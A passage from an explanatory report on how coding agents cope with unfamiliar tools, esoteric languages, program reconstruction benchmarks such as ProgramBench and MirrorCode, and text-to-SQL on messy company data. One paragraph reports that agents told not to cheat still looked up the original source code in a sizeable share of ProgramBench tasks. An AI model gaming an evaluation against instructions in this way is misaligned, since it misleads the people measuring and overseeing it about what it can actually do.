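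Checking that a package exists won't catch every invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. An agent that assumes it has the right package because the installation succeeded would accept all of these.

### Tools described at run time

Sometimes an agent gets an API's description only when it starts work, as with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools for tasks such as searching a company's messages or querying its database. When the harness connects to the server, it receives a list of the tools with their names, descriptions and arguments, and passes the list to the model. The agent therefore doesn't have to remember which tools exist, but it must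 choose among them, fill in the arguments and use the results.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests tool use with 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers. Each task offers about 15 tools on average, of which about four are necessary and the rest are plausible distractors. The request doesn't name any tool. A language model scores the final answer against a list of facts, giving full, half or no credit for each, and the answer passes if the average is at least 75%.

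In one task, a user asked for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising and for the start date and location of the company's most engaging campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper, then looked for the campaign in a data store on construction companies. It used a working tool properly, but it gave up after searching the wrong place and reported that it couldn't find any campaigns. GPT-5 found the campaigns in a Notion database and identified three that tied for most engaging.

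Of the 20 models that Bandi and colleagues tested, Meta's Muse Spark scored highest, at 82.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 40.2%. Scores have since risen, and by October 2026 Scale AI's leaderboard listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2%, Claude Opus 5 at 85.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 81.8%. The margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

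Bandi and colleagues also had an automated system assign a main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failures, from all 20 models. Problems with the tool calls themselves account for 36.7%:

- the agent called no tool at all (10.5%)
- it didn't recover from an error (10.3%)
- it chose the wrong tool (9.0%)
- it filled in the arguments incorrectly (6.9%)

The other 63.3% are mistakes in understanding the task, deciding when to stop or drawing conclusions from the results. Tool-call problems are rarer still for the best models. They caused 27.1% of Muse Spark's failures, which is about 5% of all its tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 most often failed by stopping too early (36% to 43% of their failures). Stopping too early caused under 4% of failures in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and more of their failures came from misreading or wrongly combining the information they had gathered.

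Scale AI's leaderboard page still includes an older analysis in which tool use caused 47.5% to 68.5% of each model's failures. Newer models probably partly explain the lower figure, but the company also changed the judge, the limit on tool calls and how it handles temporary errors. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8% with those changes.

These results are much better than those of the perfect-documentation experiment, although in both cases the models received descriptions of everything they needed, mixed with distractors. The models here are newer and can see the result of each call before making the next. The tasks are also easier in one respect, because they mostly involve looking things up, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tasks require a program that works on inputs the model hasn't seen. Many of the servers also connect to services such as GitHub, Slack and Google Maps, whose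 APIs have been public for years. A model may therefore know what a GitHub tool does before reading its description, but it couldn't know this about a server that a company had written for its own billing system.

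## Working out an unfamiliar language or program by running it

An agent can normally call even a very unfamiliar library from a language it knows. But some companies have their own languages, for example to describe pricing rules, and there may be no public code written in them. An agent then has to learn the language during the task, from any documentation and by running code to see what happens.

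Outsiders can't easily study a company's private language, but they can use esoteric languages as a stand-in. Programmers mostly invent these as jokes or puzzles, and hardly anyone writes real software in them. A researcher can set the same problem in Python and in an esoteric language, and if a model solves it easily in Python but fails in the other language, the difficulty must come from the language.

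### Four esoteric languages

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on four languages from an earlier benchmark, EsoLang-Bench:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. They move a pointer along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the current cell by one, read or print a character, and repeat a stretch of code until a cell reaches zero.
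- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters. Execution travels across the grid and turns when it reaches an arrow.
- Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Shakespeare programs look like the scripts of plays. The characters store values, and their lines build numbers out of nouns and adjectives.

EsoLang-Bench uses the same 80 problems in every language. The easy ones include adding two integers, and the hardest include converting Roman numerals and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In the original evaluation, models solved nearly all of the problems when they could answer in Python or JavaScript.

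An agent works through a language's 80 problems in a fixed order in a single session. It can run its code in an interpreter any number of times and see the output or errors. It can submit up to three solutions per problem, each of which is checked against six hidden tests. The result shows how many tests passed, but not which ones or why. A problem counts as solved only if one submission passes all six. The agent's files stay in place throughout the session, so it can reuse code from earlier problems.

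The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified for comparison. The "xhigh" setting makes GPT-5.4 reason for longer before it answers.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
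| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The six agents score within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their mean scores on the esoteric languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%. The lowest score, from Kimi K2.5, is a little uncertain because its published settings give the identifier of an earlier Kimi model. Without Kimi, the range is still 75 points.

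The agents ran in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), but that probably doesn't explain the gaps between agents. When Sharma and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh in OpenCode on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, both performed about as well as before. Each agent also repeated every language in two more sessions, and the differences between sessions were small compared with those between agents.

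But the contrast with SWE-bench Verified partly reflects how the two benchmarks work. Memorised repairs and faulty tests may push scores on SWE-bench Verified closer together. The esoteric-language problems have a lot in common. Many involve reading and printing numbers, which takes a surprising amount of code in Brainfuck. An agent that gets this working once can reuse the code dozens of times, while an agent that never does will fail nearly every problem. The agents' scores would probably have differed less on eighty unrelated problems.

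The gap is also smaller on other mainstream benchmarks. The same agents differ by up to 33.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and by up to 43.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. However, Haiku 4.5 accounts for almost all of the LiveCodeBench gap, as the other five agents are within 3.2 points of each other.

### Programs that write programs

The following Brainfuck program prints the letter A:

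`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

The program sets the first cell to 8, then uses a loop to add 8 to the second cell eight times, making 64. It then adds 1 and prints the character whose code is 65. Ordinary tasks take far more work. Brainfuck has no variables or functions, and a program reads input one character at a time, so it reads the number 12 as the codes for "1" and "2". A cell can't hold more than 255, so a program that handles larger numbers has to spread the digits over several cells and carry between them.

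The two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code in the interpreter and corrected the Python if something was wrong. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, which means writing a program in a familiar language to produce source code in an unfamiliar one.

Suppose a Brainfuck program keeps a total in cell 3 and a carried digit in cell 7. An agent writing the program by hand has to type four arrows to move from one to the other, and has to know where the pointer is at every step. It can instead write a Python function that takes the name "carry", looks up its cell and prints the arrows needed to get there from the pointer's current position. If the agent later needs an extra cell between the two, it can change one line of Python and generate the program again, rather than find and correct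 every run of arrows that crosses the new cell.

Opus 4.6 switched to this method during E04, one of the easy Brainfuck problems. It first submitted 1,884 bytes of hand-written Brainfuck, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed all six. The generated program was 13 times as long, but the agent only had to keep track of the Python, which is much more readable.

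The instructions didn't suggest this method, so the agents chose it themselves. To measure its effect, Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with the two strongest agents and forbade them to generate code. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Both also dropped sharply on Befunge-98. The results for Whitespace and Shakespeare were less informative, because solutions in those languages are often short or orderly enough to write directly.

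The familiar language doesn't have to be Python. With JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79, respectively.

Metaprogramming therefore explains much of the two agents' success on Brainfuck, but not all of their lead. Even when writing by hand, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, while Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 with every method allowed. Opus 4.6 must also have been better at Brainfuck itself, or at finding its own mistakes.

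### Advice and helper code

If weaker agents fail only because they don't think of the method, telling them about it should help. Sharma and colleagues wrote instructions, based mainly on Opus 4.6's sessions, telling the agent to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them locally, and regenerate a faulty part instead of patching the output by hand. In a second condition, the agents received similar advice and a small library of working code. The library included functions for assigning memory cells, doing arithmetic on decimal digits and printing numbers, as well as a Befunge-98 simulator and a file of notes, but no finished solutions or test data.

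The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Brainfuck, advice | Brainfuck, advice and code | Befunge-98, no help | Befunge-98, advice | Befunge-98, advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference. With the helper code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's unaided score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98, and GPT-5.4 mini improved nearly as much. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these two agents mainly lacked the ability to build the necessary parts, not the idea of building them. Similarly, most models failed on ndonnx even with a description of every function they needed.

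The Whitespace scores give this explanation some support. According to an appendix to the study, agents have to generate Whitespace programs with a script, because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the invisible characters. If so, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were already metaprogramming when they solved more than 80% of the Whitespace problems, so not having thought of it can't be why they failed at Brainfuck. But the main text suggests that agents could often write Whitespace programs directly, so it isn't clear how many of them used a generator.

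Helper code may also help less on other tasks than this improvement suggests. The strong agents wrote the functions while working on the same 80 problems, so the library probably contained what those problems required. For example, working code for reading, adding and printing numbers is most of the solution to a problem about adding two numbers. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini showed that they could combine the right functions, but they didn't have to work out which functions a new kind of task would need.

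A company that wants a cheap model to work in its own programming language may get more from a few tested helper functions than from a page of advice. But an engineer or a stronger agent has to write those functions first.

Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with the code, and more practice didn't help it. In another test, Sharma and colleagues gave the agents 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited interpreter runs per problem. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved on Befunge-98 but not on Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 hardly improved on either.

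Writing more doesn't fully explain why the better agents succeeded. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 problems, the easy ones, in both languages with fewer output tokens than Sonnet 4.6, and only about half as many on Befunge-98. It found a reusable method early, so the later problems took fewer tokens. This comparison covers only the three Claude models and doesn't show whether the same holds for the harder problems.

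### Rare, and also awkward

All four languages are public and documented, and the models have probably read programs in each, so none is unseen. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are rare, and they found orders of magnitude less public code in them than in mainstream languages.

The agents chose metaprogramming without a hint, but their models may have learned even this method from public code. Programmers have published tools that translate other languages into Brainfuck, and a model could have learned from them that generating Brainfuck with a program is easier than writing it by hand.

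Rarity alone doesn't explain the scores very well. Brainfuck is probably the best known of the four languages, but five of the six agents had their lowest or joint-lowest score on it. It seems to be hard mainly because it is so primitive. Even an expert who knew every rule would have trouble writing 24,500 bytes of it by hand.

The comparison with Python shows that the problems themselves are easy, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the language being unfamiliar and how much from it being awkward. A test with a newly invented language as convenient as Python would separate the two. If agents wrote it nearly as well as Python, most of the difficulty in these experiments came from awkwardness.

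A company's internal language may well be easier than Brainfuck because its designers wanted people to get work done in it. It will normally have variables, functions and ordinary numbers, so an agent may not need a generator. But an agent in a company may lack advantages it had in these tests. The four languages have complete public specifications and interpreters that run on the agent's own machine, and each problem is a short exercise with a clear right answer. A program in an internal language may run only inside a larger system, where a single test takes an hour and nobody has written down the expected result.

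So GPT-5.4 xhigh's 99.7% doesn't reliably predict how well it would do on internal languages. The score also leaves almost no room to measure improvement, since the agent failed only one of 320 problems.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

The experiments on esoteric languages always specified what the agent's program should do. An old system may have incomplete documentation and no surviving source code, so that nobody knows what it should do and the running program is the only full record of its behaviour.

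Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can learn what a program does by using it. For *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) compiled each of 200 open-source projects into a working program and removed the source code and tests. The agent gets the program and its user documentation, and must write new source code, in any language, that behaves the same way. It can run the original with any input but can't inspect the compiled file, and it has no internet connection.

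The documentation lists the program's options but rarely covers every detail of how it behaves. An agent rebuilding a sorting tool, for instance, might have to try blank lines, repeated lines and accented letters to find out how the original orders them. It has to decide which inputs are worth trying, and the hidden tests may include some it didn't think of.

To write those tests, Yang and colleagues had another agent examine each program and its source code, run it with many inputs and record the results. A typical program has 770 tests. The tests cover only behaviour that the agent being tested could in principle observe, and an audit found none that used an undocumented option.

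None of the nine models in the original study, published in May 2026, fully reproduced any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3.0% of the programs. Models did best on small command-line tools and worst on complex systems such as the video software FFmpeg and the PHP language. Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task within a week. The model solved it at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

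In June 2026, agents scored much higher on a similar benchmark, *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR. It also requires agents to rebuild programs that they can run but not read. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The table compares the two benchmarks at launch.

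| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Limit per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit |
| Tests the agent can use | none | about two-thirds |
| Requirement for a solved task | all tests pass | all tests pass |
| Opus 4.7's solve rate | 0% | 56% |

Program size explains part of the difference. All the tested models reliably rebuilt MirrorCode's small programs, such as one that generates identifiers, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. The 56% therefore includes some fairly easy tasks. ProgramBench's programs have a median length of 8,635 lines of code, and the longest has 2.7 million. But ProgramBench also has small programs, the shortest with 212 lines, and at launch no model had solved any of them.

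The agents also did far more work on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 made 93 model calls per task on average, at a cost of $3.81. On MirrorCode, it spent 14 hours and $251 rebuilding gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. One attempt at a larger program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

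Most agents on ProgramBench apparently stopped because they thought they had finished, as many did when setting up research code in DeployBench. ProgramBench's limits don't seem to have been the main reason for the smaller effort, since Opus 4.7 used fewer than 100 of the 1,000 allowed steps on average, and GPT-5.4 used 16.

This suggests that the visible tests matter. Epoch AI lets the agent run its program against them as often as it wants, so it can see that it hasn't finished and what still fails. The other third of the tests stays hidden so that an agent can't pass by storing a list of expected outputs. On ProgramBench, the agent has to think of its own tests. Nobody seems to have tested agents on the same programs with and without visible tests, so we don't know how much they help.

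Both benchmarks count a program as solved only if it passes every test, so a nearly complete program can score zero. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.99^770, or about 1 in 2,300. Real tests aren't independent, because one bug often breaks several, so the calculation is only an illustration. On MirrorCode, failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The gotree rebuild doesn't count as solved because it passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, though Epoch AI considers it nearly perfect. Strict scoring can't fully explain the low scores on ProgramBench, where Opus 4.7 rarely passed even 95% of the tests.

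Exactly reproducing a program seems to be hard even for agents that can read its source code. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) gives models the source code of a command-line program and has them rewrite it in another language, again with hidden tests. In an analysis of 120 such tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests on 89. Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced 6 of the programs, and no other model fully reproduced any. The analysis doesn't mention the two models that topped the ranking in late October 2026, so 6 may no longer be the best result.

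The programs in ProgramBench and most of those in MirrorCode are public, so models may remember some of the original code. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by requiring models to use a different language from the original. Both Opus models scored clearly lower under this rule, which could mean they had been relying on memory, but the three GPT models scored 4.2% higher and the others hardly changed. The choice of language may instead affect scores for other reasons.

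Epoch AI tested for memorised code and found that agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation, while failing on others that did. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them. It also keeps three target programs private. Epoch AI expects the same abilities to carry over to unseen codebases. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it with programs that were never public.

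Agents also need to be kept offline. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told the agents not to cheat, a panel of nine model-based judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks attempted by three of the four models tested. Most of the flagged agents had looked up the original source code, which an agent working on a lost or private system couldn't do. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are approximate.

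In both benchmarks, the agent has documentation explaining what the program is for. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, the player has to discover the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Changing the harness thus made a difference of 37 points for the same model. Because these are games, the scores are only indirect evidence of how an agent would explore an unfamiliar program.

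## Reading unfamiliar data schemas

An agent can learn a lot about an unfamiliar program by running it and reading the errors and output. Querying an unfamiliar database is less informative, because almost any well-formed query returns an answer, even when the agent has misunderstood the data.

Most company databases consist of tables linked by columns with matching values, and programs query them in a language called SQL. Models can write SQL well, but a new database's schema (the description of its tables, columns and links) and the meaning of its values are unfamiliar to them. Researchers call turning a question into a SQL query "text-to-SQL".

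### From question to query

Suppose tidegauge keeps its readings in a database, and a user asks for the highest water level at North Pier in 2025. The agent has to find the tables with readings and stations, work out what their columns mean, join the tables through a column they share, compute the maximum and check that the result makes sense. The tables turn out to be "rdg" and "stn", and the agent writes:

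```
SELECT MAX(rdg.lvl)
FROM rdg JOIN stn ON rdg.sid = stn.id
WHERE stn.nm = 'North Pier' AND rdg.yr = 2025
```

The query runs and returns 655, which the agent reports as 6.55 metres. The highest genuine reading was 4.31 metres. The agent overlooked the quality-flag column, "qf", where 4 marks readings a technician produced while calibrating the sensor. It used the right tables, join, station and year, but the query also needed a condition on "qf" to exclude those readings, and nothing alerted the agent to the mistake.

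Benchmarks therefore have to check the answer as well as whether the query runs. Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues (2025), in *BenchPress*, define execution accuracy as whether the agent's query returns the same result as a reference query. For N questions,

EX = (1/N) Σ 1[R(Ŷᵢ) = R(Yᵢ)], summed from i = 1 to N

where Yᵢ is the reference query for question i, Ŷᵢ is the agent's query, and R gives the rows that a query returns. The bracketed term counts as 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. The order of the rows normally doesn't matter unless the question asks for one.

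A wrong query can be marked correct by luck. If every reading in 2025 had been an ordinary measurement, the agent's query would have returned 431 and counted as correct. A sensible query can also be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous. For example, "top products" could mean those with the most revenue or the most units sold.

### Why scores on public databases don't carry over

Spider, BIRD and FIBEN are widely used benchmarks built on public databases. *BEAVER* (2024) introduced the first text-to-SQL benchmark built from real private data warehouses, which are large databases that combine data from across an organisation's systems. Wenz and colleagues compared all four, using the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) warehouse for BEAVER. The table's values for the three public benchmarks are calculated from the percentage differences they published.

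| | BEAVER (MIT) | Spider | BIRD | FIBEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per query | 99.8 | 18.5 | 31.2 | 161.9 |
| Tables used per query | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Aggregations (sums, counts etc.) per query | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Columns per table | 15.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Uniqueness of the schema | 45.9% | 73.2% | 79.3% | 58.8% |
| Missing values | 15.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A typical Spider query uses one or two tables, so an agent rarely has to work out how several tables fit together. FIBEN has longer queries than BEAVER and about 150 tables compared with BEAVER's 99, so size alone doesn't set company data apart. BEAVER also has more calculations per query, gaps in the data, and many columns with the same or similar names. For example, two columns called "user_id" may refer to different kinds of user. Some terms are local, such as "J-term", MIT's one-month term in January.

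According to Wenz and colleagues, leading models lose up to 70–90% of their execution accuracy on BEAVER. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best system varied by benchmark. BEAVER has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it.

*Spider 2.0* (2024) made the original Spider more realistic, with 632 problems from business use and databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the problems. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) notes that scores on the original Spider had reached 91%.

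Later scores are hard to compare with these. In May 2025, XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, removed the original setting and added one with 68 tasks in dbt, a tool that builds database tables from SQL files in a repository. Another version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions on the Snowflake cloud database. Its scoring script has become more lenient. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *APEX-SQL* that the same system, DSR-SQL, scored 35.28% with the old script and 52.83% with the new one.

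An undated post by the investor Tunguz gives top scores of 59.05% on the Snowflake version and 39.71% on the dbt version. Zolotarev (2026), writing for the software company JetBrains, says the company's Databao Agent ranked first on the dbt version in February 2026. The dbt tasks most resemble the rest of an agent's work, because the agent has to read a repository, add what is missing and run it.

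The reference answers are also unreliable. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites annotation error rates of 52.8% in a subset of BIRD and 62.8% in Spider 2.0-Snow. With errors that common, a score of 59% is a poor measure of how often a system is right.

### Messy data in several databases

Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then tried to reproduce the difficulties they described in the Data Agent Benchmark, first released in March 2026. The benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets across four database systems (PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB). Every question requires data from at least two databases.

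The companies' own data was confidential, so the researchers deliberately damaged public datasets instead. In a dataset of book reviews, the same book can be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. The researchers also deleted the publication date column and used GPT-4o to work the dates into a passage of text. In a dataset on government spending, a contract's value may be "1500000" in one row, "1.5M" in another, and written out in words in a third.

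Three agents attempted each question five times. They had a description of the databases and hints about the damage, then only the description, then neither. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over the datasets.

| Agent | Description and hints | Description only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57 | 58 | 55 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro in a simple harness | 52 | 48 | 47 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 in Claude Code | 48 | 50 | 43 |

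Even with five attempts at each question, the best agent solved only 70% of them at least once. The scoring leniently counted an answer as correct if it contained the right result, even alongside wrong statements. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones, so current agents may do better.

Without the description, the agents made 3 to 9 more tool calls per attempt and lost at most 5 points, so they could evidently work out the schema by looking at the databases. Finding the damage was harder. On the government data, where some identifiers have letters in place of digits, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 made 53.5 tool calls per attempt with the hints and 39.4 without them. It never noticed the problem without the hints, so it stopped earlier with a wrong answer.

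To find out why agents failed, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify one failed attempt per question and agent. Leaving out crashes and timeouts, the causes were:

- a correct plan that the agent carried out wrongly, such as a search for a publication year that picked up part of a book's ISBN (57%)
- a wrong plan, such as averaging each book's average instead of all the ratings (31%)
- the wrong data, such as looking for a book's language in a column that doesn't contain it (11%)
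- no real attempt (1%)

The split between the two largest causes is uncertain. When GPT-5.4 classified the same attempts, it put them at 44% and 42%, and a human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5's classifications on only 20 of 30 attempts. But in both models' classifications, choosing the wrong data was much rarer.

Many of the execution errors came from extracting facts from text. Agents nearly always did this with regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters. One pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". Dates in the patent data took forms such as "March the 18th, 2019", and no pattern covered them all. No agent answered any of the three questions about that data correctly. A language model can read such dates easily, but only Claude-Sonnet-4.6 used one for extraction, and only on one dataset.

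The low share of wrong data choices may not hold for a company's data. Fifteen of the 17 datasets have at most six tables, compared with 99 in MIT's warehouse, and the column names mostly remain readable. The datasets are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Although 62% of the questions require specialist knowledge, much of it is general, such as the rule that stock volatility should be computed from prices adjusted for splits and dividends. A model can learn such rules in training, but it can't learn one company's definition of an active customer that way.

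### Testing a guess against the data

In the harbour database, the agent could have avoided its mistake by listing North Pier's readings for 2025 by quality flag:

| qf | Readings | Lowest level (cm) | Highest level (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51,630 | 18 | 431 |
| 2 | 870 | 95 | 438 |
| 4 | 60 | 655 | 655 |

All 60 readings with flag 4 have exactly the same level, which no tide would produce, so they are probably not measurements of the sea.

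Cao and colleagues built APEX-SQL to make such checks routine. The system forms a hypothesis about a column and tests it with a small query.

1. The model plans the calculation from the question alone, without seeing the schema. This keeps it from settling on a column just because the name resembles a word in the question.
2. It goes through the schema twice, marking columns that are clearly irrelevant and columns that it needs. It drops a column only if it has marked it as irrelevant and not as needed.
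3. A separate agent for each remaining table runs queries to check whether the columns contain what the plan assumes. The model then chooses the final set.
4. An agent explores the chosen columns further before writing the final query. A fixed list of rules tells it what to check. If the plan involves ranking, for instance, the agent looks for missing values in the column that it will rank by.

On 120 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, step 2 cut the average number of columns from 3,430 to 383, and step 3 cut it to 57. For 77.5% of the questions, the remaining columns included every one needed. Without queries to the data in step 3, this fell to 68.3%. Part of the drop may be because the system also kept fewer columns without the queries, 25 on average, which made it more likely to miss one.

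In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues measured how exploration affects writing the query, separately from finding the right data. They gave eight models the correct tables and columns for the same 120 questions. Each model worked with and without exploration, and could correct a query after seeing an error in both cases. In a third condition, the models received details that GPT-5 had taken from the reference query, such as how to join the tables or parse a value. The table gives the average single-attempt success rate, in percent, for five of the models.

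| Model | No exploration | Exploration | Details from the reference query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.2 | 29.8 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31.8 | 47.9 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.9 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.5 | 63.3 | 60.9 |

Exploration raised every model's score, by 5.6 to 21.9 points. For the stronger models, it helped about as much, or nearly as much, as the details from the reference query. GPT-4o gained the least, possibly because a weaker model runs less useful queries or interprets the results less accurately. The exploring agents also made more model calls, so the gains may come partly from the extra work rather than from the data itself.

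The complete APEX-SQL system only narrowly outscored its rival DSR-SQL. With DeepSeek-R1, APEX-SQL scored 53.03% on all of Spider 2.0-Snow, while DSR-SQL scored 52.83% under the same script, a difference of about one question. DSR-SQL also queries the data while writing SQL, so the small gap isn't evidence against exploration.

APEX-SQL starts afresh with every question, whereas *SQLAgent* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent study the database before users ask anything. The agent builds queries by adding one column, condition or join at a time. If a query runs and returns a meaningful, non-empty result, the system stores it with a plain-language description and the part of the schema it uses. If the query fails, the system becomes less likely to try that combination again. When a user later asks a question, one agent selects the relevant columns, and another writes the query using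 the most similar stored examples.

On Spider 2.0-Snow, the stored examples raised execution accuracy from 14.26% to 20.10%, and dividing the work between two agents raised it to 25.78%. When Jiang and colleagues removed the examples from the two-agent system, its best score was only 14.1%, so the examples seem to matter more when two agents divide the work. Without them, accuracy also fell sharply after five rounds of revision, because the agents sometimes changed a correct query into a wrong one.

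Preparing examples in advance makes the most sense for a database that people will query often. But a stored example can be wrong. A query for the highest level at each harbour station that mistakenly included the calibration readings would still run and return plausible-looking rows, so SQLAgent could store it. Later queries based on it would repeat the error.

### Rules that aren't in the database

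An agent can't find out how to treat flag 2 by exploring the harbour database. Suppose the flag marks estimates that the office made from a neighbouring station while the sensor was broken, which an agent might guess from the dates. The highest estimate is 438, so the answer to the user's question is 4.38 metres if the office counts estimates in its official maximum, and 4.31 metres if it doesn't. Either policy is reasonable, and the readings don't show which one the office follows.

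Companies have many rules of this kind, such as when the financial year starts or which costs belong to which product. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 questions from one company's query logs, on subjects such as finance, cash management and staff. For 96% of them, the question and schema don't contain enough information for a correct answer.

For each question, experts wrote a reference query, a list of the rules the query depends on, and a longer document that includes those rules among other business material. Eight systems answered given only the question and schema, those plus the document, or those plus just the relevant rules. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored highest on average in all three conditions. Experts also answered a sample of 212 questions. The table gives execution accuracy in percent.

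| | Question and schema | With document | With relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, single answer, all questions | 5.9 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, all questions | 6.8 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, sample | 6.1 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| Experts, sample | 33.5 | 46.2 | 84.0 |

With only the question and schema, the agent loop raised Sonnet 4.6's score by less than a point. This fits the idea that exploring the data doesn't help much when the missing information is a company's own rule. It isn't proof, because Claude Code may not have explored as thoroughly as a system designed for exploration.

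Supplying the rules helped, but the agent still failed almost four in five questions. The reference queries are long, averaging 389 tokens, and the agent has to apply each rule in the right place. Document length can't fully explain the failures, since the documents average only a few thousand tokens and the score was still low when the agent received only the relevant rules. In an analysis of 982 failures by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, 54.6% had a wrong, missing or unnecessary filter, the kind of mistake the tidegauge agent made. Another 14.4% used the wrong period, part of the company or level of detail.

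The experts' 84.0% shows that most of the questions are answerable, but the experts may have already known some of the company's rules. That would also explain how they answered a third of the questions from the schema alone. Finance questions make up a third of the benchmark, and the eight systems averaged 0.1% on them even with the rules. If the sample is representative, the experts must have done far better on these questions, because missing all of them would have limited their score to 67%. Near-zero scores for every system suggest that the finance questions may also depend on unwritten conventions, such as which columns a report should contain.

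### Learning from past queries

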